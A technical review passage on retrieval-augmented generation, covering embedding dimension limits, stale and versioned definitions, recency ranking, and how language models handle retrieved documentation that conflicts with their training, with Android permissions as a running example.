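Saraga S., Arikkat and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Android Malware Detection with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, combined several of these methods in a system that detects malicious apps. It examines an app without running it and lists four kinds of features from the manifest:

- the permissions the app requests
- its services, which work in the background
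- its receivers, which react to system events
- its intent actions, which name the operations that trigger them

The database has one entry per feature, with the exact technical name and a description from Google's Android documentation. For each feature of an app, the system first looks for an exact match by name. If there is none, it accepts the most similar name, as long as the similarity is above a threshold such as 65%. It then retrieves the description by searching with both embeddings and BM25 and merging the results by reciprocal rank fusion. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small Google model, turns the descriptions into one paragraph on what the app can do. Its prompt restricts it to what the features show, without speculation.

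The paragraph goes mainly to CySecBERT, a small model trained on security text, which classifies the app as malicious or harmless. The team used 18,000 apps and counted 8,000 of them as malicious because at least one antivirus program had flagged them. They compared their system with one in which two open models, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, each described the app and Gemini merged the descriptions without retrieval.

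| Measure | With retrieval | Without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Share of malicious apps caught | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 88.4% | 90.1% |

The system with retrieval caught more malware but raised more false alarms. The two systems also used different models to write the descriptions, so retrieval may not account for the whole difference. Saraga S. and colleagues didn't check whether the descriptions were correct or how often the search found the right definition.

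Two features of the design would cause trouble after a platform update. First, the approximate matching can confuse related names. If the entry for `READ_MEDIA_VIDEO` were missing, the system would accept `READ_MEDIA_AUDIO`, because 13 of the 16 characters are the same. Second, when the system finds no similar name, it asks Gemini to write a description and stores it for later use. Gemini would write that description from its parametric knowledge, which may not include a new permission, and later runs would use it like any retrieved description.

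### Choosing tools by the same search

An agent with too many tools to list in its context can search for tool definitions in the same way. Each tool's name and description become an entry, the current task is the query, and the harness adds the top-k definitions to the context. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, took an early step in this direction with Gorilla, released in 2023. They fine-tuned a small open model to write API calls with retrieved documentation in its prompt, so that its calls could reflect changes in the documentation.

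*Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to tools that agents access through MCP. It embeds the tool definitions, searches them for each request and passes the closest matches to GPT-4o. The experiments varied k, the number of definitions selected, from 1 to 10, because a small k can leave out the right tool and a large k fills the context with definitions the agent won't use.

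*Outcome-Aware Tool Selection for Semantic Routers* (2026) compares embeddings and BM25 on 295 requests from MetaTool, a benchmark of 199 tools. For each request, several tools looked alike. Embeddings ranked the correct tool first 66.4% of the time and BM25 42.7%, so an agent that received only the top embedding result would have had the wrong tool for about a third of the requests. On ToolBench, a larger benchmark with 2,413 tools, BM25 did better than embeddings, and a combination of the two did best. Either method may do better on a new collection, which is a good reason to run both.

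### How many result lists can an embedding produce?

A query can only return what some point in the embedding space lies closest to. In a database of 1,000 entries there are about 2.6 × 10²³ different sets of ten, and each might be the right answer to some question. Weller and colleagues proved how many dimensions (numbers per embedding) a system needs at minimum before every set can come out on top:

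d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of possible sets of k entries from a database of n. Every entry in the set must score at least 2γ higher than every entry outside it. Without this gap, a tiny change in the scores could alter the results.

The proof counts how many queries fit into the space. For any two different sets S and T, it compares an entry that is only in S with an entry that is only in T. The query for S has to score the first entry higher by at least 2γ, and the query for T has to score the second one higher by at least 2γ. All embeddings have length 1, so the two queries must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap. These balls all lie within a ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them. If there are more sets than that, some set has no such query.

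For n = 1,000, k = 10 and γ = 0.1, the formula gives 53.9 / 2.4, or 23 dimensions. These are the minimum dimensions for other sizes, with the same gap:

| Entries in the database | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 23 | 135 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 |

Web search engines mostly use embeddings with fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096. A definition lookup needs to retrieve only a few passages (a small k), and the minimum number of dimensions for that is far lower.

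Embeddings can need more dimensions than the formula's minimum. The team dropped the language model and adjusted the embeddings directly, using the correct answers, until every pair of entries ranked as the top two results for some query. With 100 entries, this took more than 18 dimensions, compared with the formula's minimum of 4. Extrapolating from small experiments, they estimated that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for all pairs among about 4 million entries, and 4,096 dimensions for about 250 million.

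### The LIMIT test

The same team built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short profiles that list things a person likes. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two profiles are correct. All the correct answers come from 46 profiles, which can form 1,035 pairs, so the questions cover nearly every pair.

The scores are recall, the share of correct profiles among the top results. Even with 100 results per question, the leading embedding models struggled to reach 20%, while BM25 was close to perfect. In a smaller version with only the 46 profiles, BM25 and the embedding model E5-Mistral 7B scored as follows:

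| System | Dimensions | Recall in top 2 | Recall in top 10 | Recall in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| E5-Mistral 7B | 32 | 7.9% | 32.6% | 56.2% |
| E5-Mistral 7B | 1,024 | 24.5% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| E5-Mistral 7B | 3,072 | 29.9% | 67.8% | 85.3% |

Picking 20 of the 46 profiles at random would give a recall of 43%. The best embedding model in the test had a recall below 60% for the top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, answered every question correctly. This makes a good case for reranking with a model that can read the entries.

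Embeddings with more dimensions scored higher, and the team concluded that embedding size was the main limit. They also trained a model on similar questions about other things, but its recall in the top ten reached only 2.8%, which they took as a sign that unfamiliar text wasn't the cause of the models' poor results.

### The replies

Several papers have since disputed that conclusion. *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for top-k retrieval with cosine similarity, however large the database. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies an older version of this result to LIMIT. Each LIMIT question has two correct answers, so five dimensions are enough.

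Their construction numbers the entries 1, 2, 3, ... and gives each question a polynomial that is positive at the numbers of the correct entries and negative at all others. If entries 2 and 4 out of five are correct, −(x − 1.5)(x − 2.5)(x − 3.5)(x − 4.5) works. With k correct entries, the polynomial needs to change sign at most 2k times, so it needs at most 2k + 1 coefficients. These coefficients form the question's embedding, and in this example entry x has the embedding (1, x, x², x³, x⁴).

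This construction does not require the score gap that Weller and colleagues' formula does. For entry number 50,000, the last number in the embedding is about 6 × 10¹⁸, and after the embedding is scaled to length 1, the difference between the scores of right and wrong entries can be far too small for a computer to store reliably. The construction proves that suitable embeddings exist, but no practical system could use them.

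Bangachev and colleagues showed that the number of dimensions needed for the widest possible gap is proportional to k × ln(n/k). For k = 10, going from a million entries to a billion raises this number by only 60%. The widest possible gap shrinks as k grows. The conference version of the paper by Wang, Yin and colleagues puts it at about 1/√k for a large database, or 0.1 for sets of 100, so no number of dimensions could provide the gap of 0.2 that Weller and colleagues assumed for sets that large.

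The number of dimensions thus explains little of the failure on LIMIT, and training explains more. After Archish S and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 embedding model on part of LIMIT, its recall in the top ten for the remaining questions rose from about 1% to 40%. Some of that gain was probably memorisation, because recall in the top 50 reached 100%, as it would if the model had learned to put the same 46 profiles first for every question. The model also scored zero on a version of LIMIT with different things to like. Training on questions that combined two things worked better, with scores of 57% on LIMIT and 33% on the other version.

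The training also damaged the model's general abilities. On MS MARCO, a large set of web search questions, recall in the top 100 fell from 63% to 38%.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, compared the recall that models achieve on 20 datasets with the recall that their entry embeddings allow. They kept the entries' embeddings fixed and used the correct answers to compute a good query embedding for each question. These query embeddings gave at least 95% recall on nearly every dataset, while the models' own rarely exceeded 50% and were often below 25%. This shows that good query embeddings exist, but not that a model could compute them from the question alone.

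Fine-tuning on a dataset's own questions didn't close the gap. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, the larger model reached 98% on the questions it had trained on and 25% on new ones. A developer who fine-tunes an embedding model on Android questions should test it on questions it wasn't trained on. Wikum and colleagues caution that a different training method might do better.

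Some systems avoid the problem by storing several embeddings per entry, roughly one for each word. They score an entry by finding the closest match for every word of the query and adding up the similarities. This works more like keyword search but takes more storage and computing time. After fine-tuning, a model of this type scored 99.8% on new LIMIT questions, while the single-embedding model scored 7%. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues also proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) that for some collections a single embedding would have to be exponentially large to rank every relevant entry first, while a set of embeddings of moderate size can do it.

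Retrieval can also become less accurate as the database grows. When Archish S and colleagues added a million unrelated web passages to a collection of scientific abstracts, recall in the top ten fell by roughly 20% for single embeddings. Each added entry could score higher than the right one, which is a reason to be cautious about adding forum posts and tutorials to an index of Android definitions.

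## Why can similarity search not tell a current definition from an old one?

An entry's embedding depends only on its text, not on whether the text is still true. If a database contains a 2021 definition of Android's old storage permission, the release of Android 13 didn't change that entry's embedding, so the entry still matches questions about photos as closely as before.

Successive versions also tend to have nearly the same text. "The timeout is 1800 seconds" and "the timeout is 3600 seconds" differ by one number, so their embeddings are close together. Putting a version number in the question helps little. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) tested this with the Python library PyTorch, whose `Transformer` class gained a parameter called `bias` in version 2.1. When they asked for its default value in version 2.0, the search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven.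 The pages for versions 2.1 to 2.5 all describe the parameter, but the 2.0 page doesn't mention it. A model that reads the top results will give a default value for a parameter that version 2.0 doesn't have.

Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, tested search on 468 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as who held a post or which team a player belonged to. The database held every version of each fact, with no year in the text. When the questions asked for the current value, embedding search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time, and BM25 did so 59% of the time.

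### Contradictions and restatements

A system could try to catch outdated entries when new ones arrive. If a new fact contradicts a stored one, the system would retire the stored one, and if it merely restates it, the system would change nothing. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested whether similarity can separate the two cases, using 98 labelled pairs of facts:

| Relation of the new fact to the stored one | Pairs | Average cosine similarity |
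|---|---|---|
| Restates it | 32 | 0.800 |
| Contradicts it | 22 | 0.812 |
| Adds detail to it | 22 | 0.938 |
| Concerns something else | 22 | 0.477 |

Contradictions were slightly closer to the original than restatements were, because a contradiction often changes a single value while a restatement rewrites the sentence.

Yadav summarised the overlap with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. If two restatements score 0.9 and 0.7 and two contradictions score 0.8 and 0.6, the restatement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means the scores separate the classes perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

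The result was 0.59. The paper's abstract presents this as the figure for restatements against contradictions, but Yadav computed it for restatements against all 66 other pairs, a third of which were about something else and easy to tell apart. The paper's tables imply a figure of about 0.5 for contradictions alone, which is no better than chance. No cutoff worked well either. The best one labelled 15 pairs as restatements, five of them wrongly, and missed 22 of the 32 real restatements.

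This result comes partly from how people write. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), a typical reversal shared about 72% of its words with the original, and a typical full restatement shared about 6%. To control for this, Frias wrote 80 pairs in which reversals and restatements had matching amounts of word overlap. The two strongest embedding models then separated a reversal from a paraphrase with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, while versions of nomic-embed-text, the model family that Yadav used, stayed near chance. Better embeddings therefore carry some information about contradiction.

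That information is hard to use because the best cutoff shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on how many words the two texts shared. Frias also examined a working safety check that compared rewritten instructions with the originals and raised an alarm if their similarity fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 changes of meaning. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", and the two versions had a similarity of 0.96. The test sets were small, with ten pairs of each kind per task.

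Even a perfect contradiction detector would not identify which of two incompatible facts is current. That requires other information, such as a date, a version number or the order in which the facts arrived.

### A rule that retires old facts

Yadav's system, MemStrata, uses the order of arrival. It processes each new statement in four steps:

1. A language model turns the statement into a subject, a relation and an object. "The SESSION_TIMEOUT setting is 1800 seconds in config.py" becomes "the SESSION_TIMEOUT setting in config.py", "is" and "1800 seconds".
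2. The system looks for a stored fact with the same subject and relation.
3. If that fact has a different object, the system marks it as no longer valid, links it to its replacement and stores the new fact.
4. Searches return only facts that are still valid.

The third step, called supersession, is an exact comparison, so it needs no similarity cutoff. To test it, Yadav fed the system pairs of statements that were identical except for one value, first the old one and then the new one, and asked for the current value. The table shows how often the systems gave the old value when their instructions required an answer:

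| What changed | Questions | Plain RAG | MemStrata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function names and other code details | 30 | 40% | 3% |
| Configuration values | 20 | 35% | 0% |
| Versions of required libraries | 20 | 15% | 0% |
| API addresses and parameters | 20 | 35% | 0% |

Plain RAG did best on library versions, probably because the model treated the higher number as newer. When the model could decline to answer, plain RAG gave fewer outdated answers (5% to 30%) but declined many questions. It attempted only six of the 20 questions about configuration values.

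A further experiment supports the claim that supersession accounted for MemStrata's higher accuracy. When Yadav kept the rest of the system but retired no statements, average accuracy fell from 99% to 33%, close to plain RAG's 32%.

The statements contained no words such as "old" or "deprecated", which a model could use to recognize outdated text. In an earlier test, removing the marker "[OUTDATED]" lowered accuracy by 14 points for a RAG system with a reranker, but by only four for MemStrata. Official Android text is easier because Google's note on the old storage permission works as a label. Copies of the definition from before 2022 and most old tutorials don't have the note.

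These results are weak evidence about working systems because each test had only 20 or 30 short questions built from templates, the answering model had only 7 billion parameters, and Yadav develops MemStrata as a product. The size of the gap probably depends on all three, but the underlying problem does not, since Murshed found it with real facts and a different embedding model.

### Where replacement fails

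Superseding an old fact depends on extracting its subject and relation correctly. On facts embedded in ordinary prose, Yadav's extraction worked in only about 44% of cases, and MemStrata scored 62% against 74% for RAG with a reranker. Many changes also don't amount to one value replacing another. Yadav's follow-up, *When Old Facts Return* (2026), examined 707 fixes to Python software, and only 130 yielded a clean replacement of this kind. Most of the others changed how the code worked.

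Inconsistent names also make it harder to find the current fact. In Murshed's tests, a system that recognised subjects by their exact full names ranked the current fact first 97% of the time. This fell to 17% when later statements used shortened names, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Approximate name matching, applied both when storing facts and when reading the question, raised it to 83%. Android's exact identifiers help, but a tutorial may refer only to "the storage permission".

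Android's photo permissions are a harder case because the definitions of `READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE` and `READ_MEDIA_IMAGES` have different subjects. The rule would never connect them, so both would stay valid unless a person or program recorded the link.

A system that relies on arrival order can also restore an outdated fact when it processes the old text again. Yadav stored 130 old values from the software fixes, then the new values, and then the old statements a second time, as might happen when an agent opens an old file. MemStrata's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 10.8% because it treated each repeated statement as a new change. A guard that blocks retired values from returning raised accuracy to 97.7%, but Yadav designed it after seeing the failure and tested it on the same cases.

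The guard fails when a value actually changes back. If the system records only A, then B, then A, the last A could come from an old document or from a real reversal. The records are identical in both cases but the correct answers differ, so no rule that uses only those records can be right in both. The system needs separate evidence of a change, such as an official release note.

### Filtering by version

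Retiring the old permission everywhere would also be wrong, because a programmer whose app targets API level 32 still needs it. The database should keep both definitions and the API levels each applies to. The entry format from the previous section has a field for the first level but also needs one for the last. A filter on the first level alone would let the old permission through, since it came out long before level 34.

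Suppose the programmer who asked about external storage targets Android 14, which is API level 34. The old definition applies up to level 32, so the filter removes it. The current definition applies from level 33 with no upper limit yet, so it stays and now ranks first, with a similarity of 0.73. The model receives the right definition even with k set to 1.

If the system searches before it filters, with k set to 1, it gets the old definition, the filter removes it and the model receives nothing. The PyTorch search would fail in the same way with k set to 5, because the 2.0 page ranked seventh. Filtering first avoids this, but an approximate index that follows links between entries must still be able to pass through excluded entries, or it may not reach the permitted ones. Systems that can only filter after the search should fetch many more candidates than they need.

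Stuhlmann and colleagues tested version filters on 869 questions about software documentation. A language model identified the document and version in each question, and the system searched only that version. With GPT-5.4 mini writing the answers, this filter reached 85.5% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for plain RAG. Organising the same versions in a graph gave 86.1%, which was not a significant improvement.

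The full system reached 94.4% by also comparing consecutive versions in advance and storing a description of each change. These descriptions help with questions such as "In which version did this option first appear?", which a single page may not answer. A page for version 3.13 shows that the option exists there but not that version 3.12 lacked it. For changes that no page stated, the descriptions raised accuracy from 59% to 86%.

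The approach also worked on British legislation, where the full system answered 74.8% of 547 questions correctly, compared with 24.5% for plain RAG. A language model wrote the questions for both tests, with roughly equal numbers of each type, so the gains in everyday use could be larger or smaller.

Version filters have gaps of their own:

- **Missing versions:** When the team kept only 26% of the versions, the system named the exact version of an unstated change 20% of the time, down from 82%. It still placed 85% of the changes correctly between the versions that remained.
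- **Parallel versions:** Developers often maintain several release lines at once and copy a fix from a newer line to an older one. "The previous version" then has more than one meaning, and the team did not test such cases.
- **Several versions at once:** An app that targets Android 14 may also run on Android 12 phones, where it still needs the old permission. A filter for level 34 alone would hide it, so the search should cover every level the app supports.

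### When a fact holds and when the database recorded it

Some facts change on a date and have no version number. For these, a database can store both valid time, which is the period when the fact holds in the world, and recorded time, which is when the database received it. Database designers have separated the two since the 1980s, and the SQL standard has supported both since 2011.

Suppose a company changes its photo-privacy policy on 1 March but adds the new text to its database on 10 March. An agent that reviews an app on 5 March reads the old policy. Someone who later checks which policy applied to that review needs the valid time, which shows that the new policy was already in effect. If they also want to know why the agent used the old policy, they need the recorded time, which shows that the new text wasn't in the database yet. With only one date per entry, they could answer only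 one of these questions.

Dates are no substitute for version numbers. Android 12's rules and Android 14's rules both hold today, for different apps. Software versions also don't always come out in numerical order. Stuhlmann and colleagues note that Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day and that the documentation for 3.6.15 is newer than that for 3.8.10. A rival system that organised documents by date treated few of the version numbers in them as versions and scored 52.1% on the software questions.

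Recording when a fact was true doesn't help if the search doesn't use that information. Murshed tested Graphiti, a memory system for agents that marks replaced facts as invalid, on 150 facts. Graphiti marked most of them correctly, but its default search still returned the invalid facts and ranked the current fact first only 35% of the time. When Murshed changed the search to put valid facts first, this rose to 83%.

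The simplest way to use a date is to show it to the model next to the text. Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, answered 56% of Murshed's questions correctly with plain embedding search and no dates, and 96% with the year next to each statement. A search for current facts should still leave out retired ones by default. Yadav found that adding a note of the old value lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 84.6%. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) got 72 of 81 answers right with old versions listed as dated records, and 79 with the history written as prose.

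### Ranking recent text higher

When entries have dates but no validity periods, a system can favour the newer ones. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses this score:

score = α × cos(q, d) + (1 − α) × 0.5^(age / h)

The weight α on the cosine similarity between query q and entry d is 0.7 by default. The recency bonus has a half-life h of 14 days by default.

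A recency bonus suits news better than specifications. If the two photo definitions are four and ten years old, a half-life of 14 days leaves both with a bonus of almost zero, and the old definition ranks first on similarity alone, with a score of 0.67 to 0.51. With a half-life of two years, it still ranks first, 0.68 to 0.59. A definition can stay in force for years, so its age is a poor guide to whether it applies.

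Recency works better for choosing among entries about the same thing. Murshed fetched the two most similar statements and put the newer one first, which raised the share of questions with the current fact on top from 46% to 92.5%. But the share was only 53% for facts with three or more versions, because the current version was often not among the two. Android's photo rules already have three versions. Fetching more candidates can bring in statements about other subjects. When Yadav sorted a larger set of results purely by date, the model attempted only 72 of 130 questions, probably because recent but irrelevant statements had pushed out the right ones.

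Dates can also be wrong. When Murshed shuffled them, the share of questions for which the current fact ranked first fell from 92.5% to 48.4%. For systems that replace old facts, shuffling the order in which facts arrived lowered the share from 97.2% to 47.2%. Facts could arrive out of order if, for example, someone added the Android 12 manual to a database after the Android 14 manual.

Rerankers don't reliably correct for age. An, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FRESCO*, gave 19 rerankers old and new versions of Wikipedia passages, with dates. When a reranker placed a wrong passage above the right one, the wrong passage was an outdated one in roughly 85% to 98% of cases. The team then compared ways of making rerankers favour newer passages. Their measure, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the right passages move up the list:

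| Method | Facts that change | Facts that don't change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B alone | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| TempRALM, which adds a score for dates | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B with an improved instruction | 77.7 | 61.0 |

Adding a score for dates improved results on changing facts but made other results much worse. Automatically searching for a clearer instruction to the reranker gave the same improvement without this harm.

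A language model used as a reranker can also give dates too much weight. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added invented publication dates to passages and had seven models rerank them. All seven moved passages with newer dates up, in one case by 95 places. When two passages were equally relevant, the new dates reversed a model's preference up to 25% of the time on average. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones were less affected. The experiment changed only the dates, whereas the FRESCO passages also differed in content, so a date can affect a ranking and still matter less than the detail in an old passage. Fang and colleagues also point out that small edits often reset a web page's date, so a page about Android 12 with a corrected typo could look newer than the Android 14 manual.

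Another option is to represent dates alongside the embedding. In *TEMPS*, Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026) left an existing embedding model unchanged and trained a second component to compare the periods mentioned in the question and the passage. The system adds this component's score to the cosine similarity. On one test of time-sensitive search, the right passage came first only 25.4% of the time, up from 19.9% for the best earlier system. Such a model also wouldn't recognise "API level 34" as a date.

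Preferring recent text also gives the wrong definition to a programmer who maintains an app for API level 32, because the newest definition includes a permission that Android 12 doesn't have.

### Questions that name no version

A filter needs a version or a date, and many questions contain neither. In *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering*, Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar (2026) used a small model to sort questions into three kinds: about the present, about a past date, or unrelated to time. Their system then searched a period suited to the question, such as a narrow window for an exact date and a wide one for a decade.

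The three university researchers compared their system with a fixed filter of two years either side of the date in question. On 77 templated questions, their system scored 94.8% and the filter 93.5%, a difference that could be chance. On 193 held-out questions about people and organisations, their system did better, scoring 76.2% against 68.4%. The difference on 500 questions about Wikipedia pages could also be chance. Most of the gains came from keeping only passages about the right subject and from choosing the right sentence, so sorting the questions added little.

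An agent working on software can often tell from the project which version it needs. An Android project's build file, for example, contains the target API level, which the harness can add to every search even if neither the user nor the model mentions a version. When a question isn't tied to a project, the system can return the current definition along with the API levels it applies to, so that a programmer who needs an older definition can ask again.

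## Does the model use the right definition once it has been retrieved?

Even when searching and filtering put the right definition in the context, two kinds of contradiction can keep the model from using it. In a context-memory conflict, the retrieved text contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. For example, a model trained on years of tutorials that use `READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE` to access photos may retrieve a definition in which the permission has no effect from API level 33. Retrieved texts can also contradict each other, as when a search returns both the current definition and a copy from 2021. A better database can fix this second kind of conflict by removing the old copy, but the first kind remains because the model's parametric knowledge doesn't change.

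### Documentation that contradicts parametric knowledge

ClashEval (2024), an early benchmark of conflicts between retrieved documents and a model's own knowledge, gave models documents with altered facts. The models often accepted a false statement even when they had answered correctly without the document, though less often when the statement was very implausible. Outdated knowledge is the opposite case, where the document is right and the model is wrong.

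Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested this with code. They collected 270 changes to Python libraries such as NumPy and SciPy from releases after December 2023. Of these, 45 replaced an old function with another, 128 modified an existing function and 97 added a new one. All 11 models tested had been trained on older data. For each change, a model had to write a short program that used the new or modified function. The prompt contained a brief description of the change, either alone or with the function's full documentation, including its parameters and examples.

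The team measured two things. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether each program made at least some use of the change, and its judgments matched human labels 91.4% of the time. The team then ran the programs that did so in the library version that introduced the change. The paper's main figure, the executable rate, covers only these programs. The last column of the table adds up the paper's detailed results to show how many of all the programs used the change and ran:

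| Contents of the prompt | Used the change | Of these, ran | Share of all programs that used the change and ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 75% | 43% | 34% |
| Description and documentation | 93% | 66% | 58% |
| Description and documentation, with reasoning and a self-check | 95% | 74% | 67% |

(The middle two columns give the three kinds of change equal weight, so multiplying them doesn't exactly give the last one.)

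Documentation made the biggest difference. A description might list a function's new parameter but omit the values it accepts, so the model has to guess them.

In the third row, the prompt included instructions to reason about the documentation before writing, then check the program against it and rewrite if necessary. The executable rate rose from 66.4% to 73.9%, or about 7.5 points. The 11.33% improvement the paper reports is relative. Most of the gain came from the self-check, since reasoning beforehand alone raised the rate only to about 68%.

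Modified functions were the hardest. With documentation, 58% of the programs that used them ran, compared with 64% for new functions and 77% for replacements. A modified function keeps its name while its parameters change, so the model has learned a version that no longer works. A new function has no older version that the model could use by mistake, and many of the replacement functions were already in the libraries before the models' training ended.

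### What the models got wrong

Even with the best prompt, 195 of the 2,970 programs did not use the change. In 42% of these the model ignored the change altogether, in 16% it used only the old function, and in 12% it mixed old and new. For example, when the documentation described a new NumPy function called `unique_values`, GPT-4o mini called the older function `unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name. When models failed to use a newly added function, they invented one that didn't exist 63% of the time.

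Another 781 programs used the change but didn't run. Wrong parameters caused 27% of these failures, and false assumptions about how the function behaves, such as what type of result it returns, caused 16%. In 48% of cases the error was unrelated to the change, often a simple syntax mistake.

Context-memory conflict therefore explains only some of the failures. The clearest cases are the roughly 56 of 2,970 programs that used the old function, alone or alongside the new one. Some other failures probably also come from this conflict, because a model that ignores a changed parameter is in effect using the old version. The experiment can't show how many, since it had no comparison in which the documentation agreed with what the models already knew.

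The models were also small or old. Ten were open models with between 1.3 and 34 billion weights, and the eleventh was GPT-4o mini, whose training data ends in October 2023. GPT-4o mini did best. Out of 270 cases, it wrote a working program that used the change in 153 with the description alone, 195 with documentation and 215 with the self-check.

### Tests on newer models

Repeating the experiment on current models would not test the same thing. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists stated training cutoffs as late as June 2026. A model with that cutoff has probably been trained on the library changes from 2024 and 2025, so the documentation would no longer contradict what it learned. A new test would need changes from the last few months and would have to be updated for each new generation of models.

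Rasyidi and Faiz (2026) ran the closest test on more recent models, reported in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*. They asked 17 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, to write code for three versions of Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. When a program worked in the requested version but failed in a newer one, they gave the model the program, the error message and notes on what had changed, and asked for a repair. Depending on the model, 19% to 59% of the repairs worked.

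The average combines very different results for different versions. Several strong models repaired every program that had to work in version 2.0, while several models repaired almost none for version 1.3. Some of the failures may be mild, because the benchmark did not count a program as passing if it ran with a deprecation warning, and such warnings were common among the stronger models. Version 2.0 came out in March 2025, early enough for some of the models to have learned it in training, so the notes may have contributed little to their success with it.

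Tests with facts instead of code have given mixed results. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, describe two earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions on whether supplied text can settle conflicts over facts that change. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, found that smaller models rarely detect the conflict, while larger ones detect it but fail to act on it. Prompting the models to consider whether a fact might have changed made them mention change more often but did not make them more accurate.

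This result differs from that of the self-check in the coding experiment, which did help. The self-check gave the model a list of specific things to verify against a document, such as whether the old function still appeared in the program. A general reminder that facts change gives the model nothing specific to check. For an Android agent, "check that every permission in this manifest still has an effect at API level 36 according to the definitions above" is likely to work better than "remember that permissions change".

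### Retrieved texts that contradict each other

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the context contains both the old and the new version of a fact. They used a list of 455 numbered statements in which later statements replace earlier ones. An early statement might say that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one that Thomas Kyd did. The correct answer was always the later statement. Of the 100 questions, 74 had an older version of the answer in the list.

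In the first experiment, a BM25 search picked statements up to a set number of tokens, and Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024, answered from them. The context always included the current statement.

| Retrieved text | Average number of statements | Accuracy when an older version existed | Accuracy when none existed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 4 | 26% | 100% | 45% |
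| 128 tokens | 9 | 20% | 96% | 40% |
| 256 tokens | 17 | 16% | 92% | 36% |
| 512 tokens | 34 | 12% | 88% | 32% |

Adding more text to the context lowered accuracy, even though both conflicting versions were already there at 64 tokens. The additional statements were mostly unrelated and made an already difficult choice harder. In a longer list of 2,310 statements, accuracy fell from 69% with the least text to 58% with the most.

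The second experiment kept the amount of text the same in both conditions. For each of the 74 questions whose statement had an older version, the model read four statements. In one condition, it read the current statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the old statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. The prompt explained that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones.

| Model | Current statement and three unrelated ones | Current statement, old statement and two unrelated ones |
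|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 87.8% |

In all 50 cases in which a model went from right to wrong, it gave the old answer.

The cause is less clear than the size of the effect, because the "current" facts in this test are false. In the list, for example, the capital of France is Harare, while in the old statement it is Paris. When the model chose the old answer, it may have been following the older statement, its parametric knowledge, or both. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with unfamiliar names or with the order of the statements reversed.

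The first column also shows that parametric knowledge alone did not decide the answer. When only the false statement was in the context, both models answered in line with it every time. They made errors only when a retrieved text agreed with what they had learned in training. An old Android definition is such a text, because it matches the tutorials in the training data.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. When an earlier version encouraged the model to answer "unknown" if unsure, Qwen2.5 declined to answer 34 of the 74 questions even when no old statement was present.

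### Old code in the context

Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, ran a similar test with real changes to 17 functions in five Python projects. A model had to complete code that called one of these functions, and the prompt contained the current definition, the previous one, both or neither. The prompt did not indicate which definition was newer.

| Definition in the context | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B used the old form | GPT-4.1 mini used the old form |
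|---|---|---|
| Current only | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Old only | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Both | 4 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Neither | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

Without a definition, both models got only one of the 17 calls right, so they had little parametric knowledge of these functions. They didn't write the old form either. The old definition alone therefore misled them into writing code that no longer works. In 22 of the 28 such cases, the model left out an argument that the current function requires.

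Adding the current definition fixed most of these errors, and the order of the two definitions made no difference to the totals. But four or five errors in 17 is still a high rate when the context contains the right answer. The sample is small, and the team had kept only functions that Qwen2.5-Coder could call correctly when given the current definition.

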